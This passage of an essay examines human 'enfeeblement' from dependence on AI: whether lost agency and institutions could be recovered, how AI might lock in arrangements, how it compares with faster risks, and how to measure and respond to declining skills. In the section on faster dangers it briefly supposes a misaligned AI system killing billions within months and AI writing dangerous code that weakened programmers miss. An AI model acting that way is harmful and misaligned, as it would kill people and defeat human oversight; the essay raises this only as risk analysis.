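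Lost institutions are harder to replace than lost skills. A machine can teach one person to read a balance sheet, but a court or a trade union needs many people who know their roles and trust one another. A town that had not held a public meeting for eighty years would have to relearn how to run one and how to accept a lost vote peacefully. Still, people have rebuilt institutions after long gaps. Czechoslovakia held free elections in 1990, more than forty years after the Communists took power. But it had democratic neighbours to copy and a public that wanted change, and a world made up entirely of cities like Ana's would have neither.

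People might also not want to recover. This obstacle is the most likely to reduce the chance of recovery over time, because people who no longer miss their agency won't teach their children to miss it. But people vary, so at least a few would probably still want it back. If only one person in a million were restless, a population of ten billion would contain ten thousand such people. They could probably regain a good deal of agency for themselves unless somebody stopped them, perhaps with rules, drugs or very skilful persuasion. They might not be able to regain much for everyone else, who would be free to ignore them.

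AI could also make any arrangement last longer. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that this century might lock in values, institutions and distributions of resources that shape civilisation indefinitely. Forethought's essay collection *Better Futures* says this could happen through greater control over the future and through less disruption. Both apply to Ana's world. Machines could go on enforcing a rule long after everyone had forgotten the reason for it, and they would prevent disasters that might have ended people's complacency.

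This is the best argument for permanence, because it explains why recovery would get harder with time. But it depends on how people set up the machines, which could preserve a right to change the rules as reliably as the rules themselves.

### Would faster dangers strike first?

Enfeeblement would probably take generations, whereas a misaligned AI system or an engineered disease could kill billions of people within months. If one of those disasters comes first, people won't have time to become enfeebled. So perhaps people should deal with the faster dangers first.

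This reduces the importance of enfeeblement, but by less than one might think. If we use Dickens's 50 per cent for a fast catastrophe and assume, purely for illustration, that a surviving civilisation has a 10 per cent chance of becoming permanently enfeebled, the overall chance of permanent enfeeblement is 5 per cent, half what it would be without the fast dangers. That would still be far too high to ignore. The early stages of enfeeblement could also make the fast dangers worse. A programmer who cannot debug code without AI is less able to notice when an AI system has written something dangerous, and this problem could arise within years.

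Waiting to address enfeeblement has a particular drawback, because future people may have lost the ability or the wish to do anything about it. Dickens observes that if future people cannot put civilisation on a good course, it is unclear why we should expect to succeed, so it may be better to save money and let them spend it. That is sensible for most problems, since they will probably be richer and know more. But Dickens also replies that civilisation may become harder to steer as it grows, and this reply is especially strong for enfeeblement.

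Some precautions need so few resources that they don't compete with work on faster dangers. Practising running a power station by hand, for example, helps engineers cope if a cyberattack shuts down its computers next year, and it also helps keep later generations from forgetting how the station works.

### Noticing the decline

A slow decline is easy to miss. If average numeracy fell by half a per cent a year, it would fall about 5 per cent in a decade, which people could put down to a bad curriculum or an unlucky sample. After a century it would be down 39 per cent, and hardly anybody alive would remember how capable people used to be.

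Critch and Krueger's proposal to keep measuring people's abilities and health would help with this. They want measures that people can agree on in advance. The tests would also have to stay the same for decades, and people would have to take them without AI. Otherwise each generation would judge itself by the standards of the last one, as Vashti did with her music.

Some of this measurement already happens. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, tested adults in 2022 and 2023 and compared the results with those from about a decade earlier. Among the countries with comparable data, literacy had clearly improved only in Finland and Denmark, and had stayed level or fallen elsewhere. Most of that decade came before chatbots, so they can't be the main cause. To measure AI's effect, countries could introduce it in some randomly chosen schools a few years before the others, then compare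 how well pupils do without it.

Falling scores may also be harmless, since a society could become worse at arithmetic while governing itself just as well. Critch and Krueger warn elsewhere that too many alarms that turn out to be unreasonable could stop people from listening to later ones. It would therefore help to test the abilities a society would need if its machines failed, such as restarting a power grid or auditing a budget. It would also help to ask people about their own aims, because a numeracy test doesn't measure whether people want to use the skill.

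Somebody also has to act on the results, and people in an idle country might ignore even excellent annual statistics. One solution is to decide on the response beforehand. A law could require schools to change how they use AI if numeracy fell 10 per cent below its starting level. At half a per cent a year, that fall would take about 21 years, so most of the people who passed the law would still be alive to insist on it.

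### When each description is right

Enfeeblement would be a catastrophe of its own if it reached nearly everyone, left them with far worse lives than they could have had, and became less and less likely to be reversed. All three conditions have to hold. The second depends on how valuable agency is, or on what else people lose with it, such as the chance to create many more good lives. A slow decline in population that ended in extinction would also qualify.

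Enfeeblement can be a risk factor under weaker conditions than it would need to be a catastrophe of its own. It only has to make people worse at preventing or surviving disasters for a while, in ways that machines do not make up for. The loss could be partial and last a few decades. Even a hedonist can accept that such a loss is a risk factor, though the people affected may be perfectly happy.

Enfeeblement is a social problem if the losses stay within certain skills, places or generations, and enough people can still notice and respond to them. Like mass unemployment, it could still spoil millions of lives. But teachers, employers, doctors and governments could deal with it by ordinary means, and could try again when a remedy failed.
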